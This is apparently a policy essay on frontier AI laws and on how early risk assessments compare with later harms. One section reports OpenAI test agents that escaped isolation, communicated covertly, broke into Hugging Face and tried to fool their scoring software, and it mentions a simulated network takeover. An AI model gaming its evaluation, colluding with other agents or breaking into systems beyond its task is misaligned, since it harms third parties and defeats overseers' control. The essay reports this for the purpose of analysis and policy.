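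In October it emerged that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. One case was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

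Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer's duties to test, document and report may therefore begin only at release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

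That exception is sensible for a small prototype, but not for a system that can attack other companies. The Commission also says developers must notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty starts before release. That duty doesn't settle whether a developer breaks the law when a model escapes during a test. If the narrow reading prevails, the Act will have the same weakness as company frameworks that focus on public release.

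The AI Office is also small. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Huxiu reports that it sent its first requests to more than 30 companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded companies' frameworks, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, and that its first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, its known steps are requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil-society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement in late November.

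### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 (2025) legally requires what the leading companies already did voluntarily. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Whenever it releases a frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outside evaluators played. It can include this summary in a system card.

xAI released Grok 4 about six weeks before it published the model card. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, well above California's threshold, so the same delay today would break the law's rule on timing. SB 53 also covers models that only a company's own staff use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries, but before 2026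 no American state received any.

SB 53 leaves the content of the framework almost entirely to the company. The company must describe its thresholds, but no government body decides whether they are too high. If it weakens them, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In 2025, xAI dropped its cyber thresholds after Grok 4 exceeded them. It could have done this under SB 53 as long as it published the change and gave a reason.

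Its definition of harm is narrow too. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That excludes the teenager who received harmful advice from ChatGPT for months, and would exclude a ransomware campaign that ruined hundreds of small firms one at a time. The definition of a reportable incident is similarly narrow. If an AI agent broke into another company's network without injuring anyone or causing catastrophic damage, its developer would have to report this only if the model had deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

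New York nearly adopted a much stronger law. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it only after lawmakers agreed to change it. The amended version follows California's law closely. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the amended version does not require third-party audits and sets lower fines than the original.

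New York's amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can consider further reporting requirements without a new law, whereas California would need its legislature to act.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result, and they have a right to see unredacted versions of what the company publishes. METR, by contrast, works at Anthropic by invitation. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditors check whether each company complies with its own standards. A company could therefore pass by following a weak framework.

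Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Developers are unlikely to build a separate model for the rest of the country, so DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard.

### The trouble with a compute threshold

All four laws use training compute to decide which models need the closest attention. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The states' threshold is 10²⁶. The table estimates training compute for four models whose developers publish parameter and token counts, using the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per training token. The number for Grok 4 is Epoch AI's estimate.

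| Model | Training operations | Compared with the EU's 10²⁵ | Compared with the states' 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15 × 10²³ | 32 times below | 317 times below |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times below | 30 times below |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 times below | 34 times below |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 times below | 15 times below |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times above | 5 times above |

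GPT-3 belongs below the EU's threshold, but DeepSeek-V3 is harder to classify. It has almost four times as many parameters as GPT-3, but the formula counts only the 37 billion that are active. Counting all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The sparse design that reduces the compute needed to train such models also helps keep them out of the strictest rules. The developers of these three open-weight models also published far less about dangerous abilities than the leading American companies did.

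The figures for the open-weight models cover only pretraining, but the laws also count later training. GLM-5 would exceed the EU's threshold if later training added about 46% to its pretraining compute. For DeepSeek-V3, later training would have to add roughly twice the compute used in pretraining. Outsiders usually can't check whether a model exceeds the threshold, because developers seldom publish how much compute they used for reinforcement learning.

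The EU's threshold is also too low given how many models are likely to pass it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably do so within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher number to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about the dangers of AI for years, also supported a revision.

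A fixed compute threshold can be too low for some models and too high for others. Training budgets keep growing, so ordinary models eventually reach a level of compute that only the most advanced ones reached in 2023. Training methods also improve, so a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of ability, and a dangerous model may stay under the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models, but it would also make dangerous models more likely to fall below it.

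California Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same weakness.

Developers decide before training how much compute to use, so a compute threshold is still a reasonable way to determine who must notify the authorities, but it is a poor measure of whether a model is safe.

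The EU's law lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can consider the model's parameters, training data, test results and number of users, so it could designate DeepSeek-V3 if the evidence supported it. But it has to designate each model separately, and a designation can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. SB 53 gives California no such power, but the state's Department of Technology will review the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes to the legislature.

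### Federal practice in 2026

The United States has no federal law like these. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Six months later he issued another order giving the government a role in testing models.

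The June 2026 order deals with hacking ability. National security agencies set a classified threshold and decide which models reach it. They then ask participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the developers release them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, assess the standard, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners.

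Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. That description is reasonable, because a company can hardly refuse a request from a government that has just forced a competitor to withdraw its models.

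An ordinary licensing system would at least have published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The federal government can stop a release but doesn't explain its reasons. California requires companies to explain themselves, though it has little power to stop them. The federal threshold also concerns only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus might not meet it.

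### Acting early or acting late

The EU has faced both risks in the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, acting too early and acting too late. It chose a compute threshold in 2023 that experts soon considered out of date, but it gained the power to fine developers only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, less than two weeks earlier.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment whose lead writer is Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a way out of the dilemma. Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies check their claims. If a practice fails, legislators can learn from it before writing a stricter rule. The report treats SB 53 as a first step and recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate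 models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

This is a sensible approach to a technology that changes every few months, but so far California has trusted companies much more than it has verified their claims. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives companies' reports but has no right to test their models. The EU has that right, and Illinois will have auditors from 2028. Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the companies' reports. The report discloses these moves, and they don't make its argument wrong.

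Critics who think these laws are too weak can find plenty of evidence in the texts. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch". The state fines are also tiny for the companies involved. At its reported revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI takes in California's maximum of $1 million about every 20 minutes, and New York's maximum of $3 million in about an hour. The EU could fine a company of that size far more, roughly $800 million.

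Others think the rules are too burdensome. Companies complained about the AI Act before its duties began, and Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) describes the Commission's guidelines as partly a response to those complaints. The Trump administration's fear of 50 conflicting state laws is reasonable in principle, because a small company could not keep up with 50 sets of deadlines and definitions. But the three states' laws are nearly identical, and their main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, most of which were already publishing frameworks and system cards.

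The complaint about burden is stronger in Europe, where the Act has no such revenue limit and the threshold is ten times lower. A developer with a modest model just above 10²⁵ operations may have to do much of the same paperwork as OpenAI. If a few dozen people at the AI Office have to read all of it, they will have less time for the models most likely to cause harm.

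## Comparing the assessments with what happened

The only way to tell whether a risk assessment was right is to compare its predictions with what happened. Most early assessments of language models gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score them as strictly as weather forecasts. Readers can still check whether, and how, each harm they named occurred.

Assessors correctly predicted some harms, such as biased answers. Other harms they predicted, such as machine-written propaganda that changes how a country votes, have not yet appeared on the scale they feared. Some harms that occurred were not on the early lists. Developers may also have prevented some of the harms that assessors predicted.

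Averted harms are the hardest to prove, because the evidence is that nothing happened. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during GPT-2's staged release. That could mean the caution worked, the model was never very dangerous, or misuse went unnoticed.

Such proof is almost impossible when disasters are rare. If safeguards cut the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic from 1.5% to 0.3%, the chance of a year without one would rise only from 98.5% to 99.7%, so one such year would be almost no evidence that they work. It would take about 250 such years in a row for the record to be 20 times as likely with the safeguards as without them. Blocked attempts are better evidence, but a blocked user may switch to another company's model.

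### Propaganda and persuasion

In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading news, and in 2021 Bender and colleagues worried about extremists filling message boards with generated text. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two real campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point impact scale. Few earlier campaigns had scored above 1 or 2.

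The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank in Latin America with a fictitious woman as its leader. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they recruited local staff, who apparently did their research in good faith and produced much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake clip in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, and the government had to deny it.

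The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, but these got few likes, views or replies.

The bulk comments are closest to what people feared in 2019, and they had the least effect. Both campaigns had more effect by relying on the credibility of real employees and real editors. OpenAI said they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. This evidence is limited because a government's denial shows that a false claim spread, but not how many people believed it. OpenAI can also see only what people do with its own models, so its report would miss a group that used an open-weight model.

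In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether these campaigns change public opinion. Two experiments from 2026 help answer that question.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate a policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved the ratings, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

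| Persuader | Average shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had three weeks' notice and paid time for research. But they took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims a persuader made seemed to matter most, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

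Compared with a neutral chat, the AI also raised people's donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

These effects faded, however. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

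The other experiment is closer to what a propagandist might do with a popular chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot covertly argue against people's opinions of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of public opinion to about the 51st percentile. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly had about ten times the effect.

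These results suggest that covert mass persuasion is less dangerous than many people feared, and that open conversation with a chatbot is more dangerous. But the first experiment used paid volunteers, and a campaign can't easily get millions of voters to argue with a chatbot for 14 minutes. The second experiment covered only one policy. A shift that small could still decide a very close election if the company behind a chatbot produced it across all its users, and early assessments focused more on misuse by outsiders than on misuse by a model's owner. For now, propaganda is mostly a harm that people foresaw but that hasn't reached the scale they feared.

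### Chatbots that imitate people

Bender and colleagues ended their 2021 paper with a warning about systems that convincingly imitate people. They called work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development" and said researchers needed to understand its effects to prevent foreseeable harm.

Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, opened to the public 18 months later. One of its founders, Noam Shazeer, had helped write the paper on Switch-C. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had taken his own life after months of intimate conversations with one of the characters. Other families sued too. In late 2025 the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several of the cases. Futurism reported in October 2026 that the company had declared bankruptcy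 (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

Because of the settlements, no court decided whether the chatbot caused the boy's death, and a suicide rarely has a single cause. The number of lawsuits also doesn't show how common such harm is among millions of users. But these cases are close to what Bender and colleagues had warned about in print before the product existed. A company that had taken the warning seriously could have tested long conversations with vulnerable teenagers, or kept teenagers off the service from the start.

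### Electricity

Bender and colleagues focused on the energy used in training but noted that running a model for its users might use far more in the long run. The International Energy Agency's figures cover all data centre activity, including storing photographs, streaming films and processing payments. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) gives data centres' consumption in 2025 as about 485 terawatt-hours. In November 2026 the agency projected that this would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

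AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the projected increase, or nearly 390 terawatt-hours a year, which is more than Britain uses. Language models use only part of that, since the same kinds of chips also generate video and select advertisements. Outsiders can't work out how much, because most developers disclose nothing about their models' energy use.

A single chatbot answer uses very little electricity, so individual users have little reason to feel guilty about asking short questions. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, a billion requests a day would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.02% of what data centres used in 2025. That figure leaves out training, and an agent that works for hours uses far more than a short answer does. Bender and colleagues were right that energy would become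 a serious problem for the industry, although the most striking number they cited was much too high.

### Bias and leaked personal data

Bias in language models has persisted, though in a form that early tests would have missed. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how models responded to paired texts in African American English and standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in imaginary trials. Larger models expressed less open prejudice about Black people but more hidden prejudice. OpenAI's test of GPT-3 looked at the words that followed explicit mentions of race, so it might have shown an improvement while the discrimination got worse.

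Models have also leaked personal data, as Bender and colleagues expected. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200, and some contained people's contact details. These studies show that models have discriminated and leaked personal data, but they tested models that are now old, so they are a poor guide to how often today's models do either.

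### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The early lists contain very little about agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had over a thousand records of the agents' actions, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

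On July 8 OpenAI started a hacking test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days. Roughly 700 later took part in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could fool it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports the same explanation from Cotra. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they wrongly believed that the software would check how they had reached their answers. Early news reports said that the agents were after the answers to the test, but the agents had found a way to produce those within hours.

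In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside the task, but they joined in because it would help the other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. In 2021, no one had listed hundreds of models cooperating to cheat as a risk.

OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20, and it said so publicly the following day.

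The investigation was limited mostly to the week from July 7 to July 13. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, though the researchers said they had noted any redactions that were important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own report left out the instructions it had given the agents, which is unfortunate because the wording might show how strongly the agents were pushed to succeed by any means.

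#### Which assessment should have caught it

ExploitGym was part of a risk assessment, but the attack happened during the test, before there were finished results to check. The models were also running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products.

No one had assessed the risks of the test itself. Before the first agent started, someone should have asked what these models could reach if they ignored the instructions, and who would notice. Chemistry laboratories routinely assess such risks before an experiment. Checking the tasks would also have helped, because OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to spend on a task that might be impossible.

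OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. According to Forlini, the activity that led to the attack began in May, and OpenAI's report says that unintended communication between agents rose sharply during training. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across the major developers.

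So the attack counts as unforeseen only by the standard of the early lists. By 2026 the general danger was well known, although probably nobody expected this particular chain of events. That difference may matter in court, because California sued OpenAI in November and, according to the Los Angeles Times, called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### Whether the parrot comparison hid the risks of competence

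One explanation for the missing entries is that influential critics thought language models couldn't do much. If a model is a stochastic parrot whose readers supply the meaning, its competence is largely an illusion, and the main danger is that people will trust it. Bender and colleagues assumed that users who asked for dangerous knowledge would get answers that weren't credible and served only as clues for a better search. They also worried that researchers were being "led down the garden path", building ever larger models without getting closer to general language understanding.

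Results from 2026 are strong evidence against this part of the paper. OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem was accepted by proof-checking software, which does not read meaning into text as a person might. GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of a simulated company network also did not depend on how anyone interpreted its output. Philosophers can still dispute whether such a system understands anything, but a risk assessor needs to know what it can do.

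Bender and colleagues were describing the models of 2021, which had only learned to predict text and were indeed unreliable. The paper probably did not cause the wider failure to expect such abilities, since superforecasters also underestimated AI progress, as did many AI researchers who had no objection to large models.

Most of the harms in Bender and colleagues' paper don't depend on whether models understand anything. They noted that the risk from leaked data "doesn't hinge on seeming coherence". Electricity use and discrimination by a program that sorts job applications don't depend on understanding either. Some of the harms get worse as models improve. For example, a teenager is more likely to become attached to a chatbot that remembers the last conversation and responds sensibly. The paper was wrong about what models would become able to do, but a developer who had acted on its list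 of harms would still have prevented real harm.

### Prediction before release or resilience after it

A different lesson from these mistakes is that developers and governments rely too much on prediction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace of that transformation will depend more on people and organisations than on the models. Clinical trials, for example, would still take years even if AI designed drugs rapidly. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want a broad set of defences that doesn't rely only on making models behave well or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They consider resilience the most neglected of these defences and want it to become central.

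Resilience is the ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. A hospital with good backups can survive a ransomware attack whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code. Unlike a list of predicted harms, resilience can help against harms that nobody predicted.

Several of the cases above support the argument. Bolivia's government answered the false story about water, and eight weeks of covert argument barely changed people's opinions. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in days before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. None of these defences required predicting what a particular model would do.

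But slow institutions don't hold back every kind of harm, because attackers can use an AI system without the approval that a hospital may take years to give. OpenAI's agents broke into another company three days after starting a test. Kapoor and colleagues could rightly answer that this is why defences have to exist beforehand, but deciding which defences to build first still requires some prediction. For instance, the months of warning before open-weight models catch up are useful only if somebody has tested the closed model and published the result.

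Relying on resilience also shifts the burden of safety from the companies that build models to the schools, hospitals and small businesses that must defend themselves. That may be unavoidable for models people have already downloaded, but it does not justify releasing the next one without testing it.

The argument for resilience is strongest where people can notice a harm and repair it, as with a false news story or a stolen password. In such cases, developers probably put too much effort into forecasting and too little into helping the victims. The argument is much weaker for an epidemic, which could kill a great many people before any institution could adapt, or for a child's death, which is irreversible.
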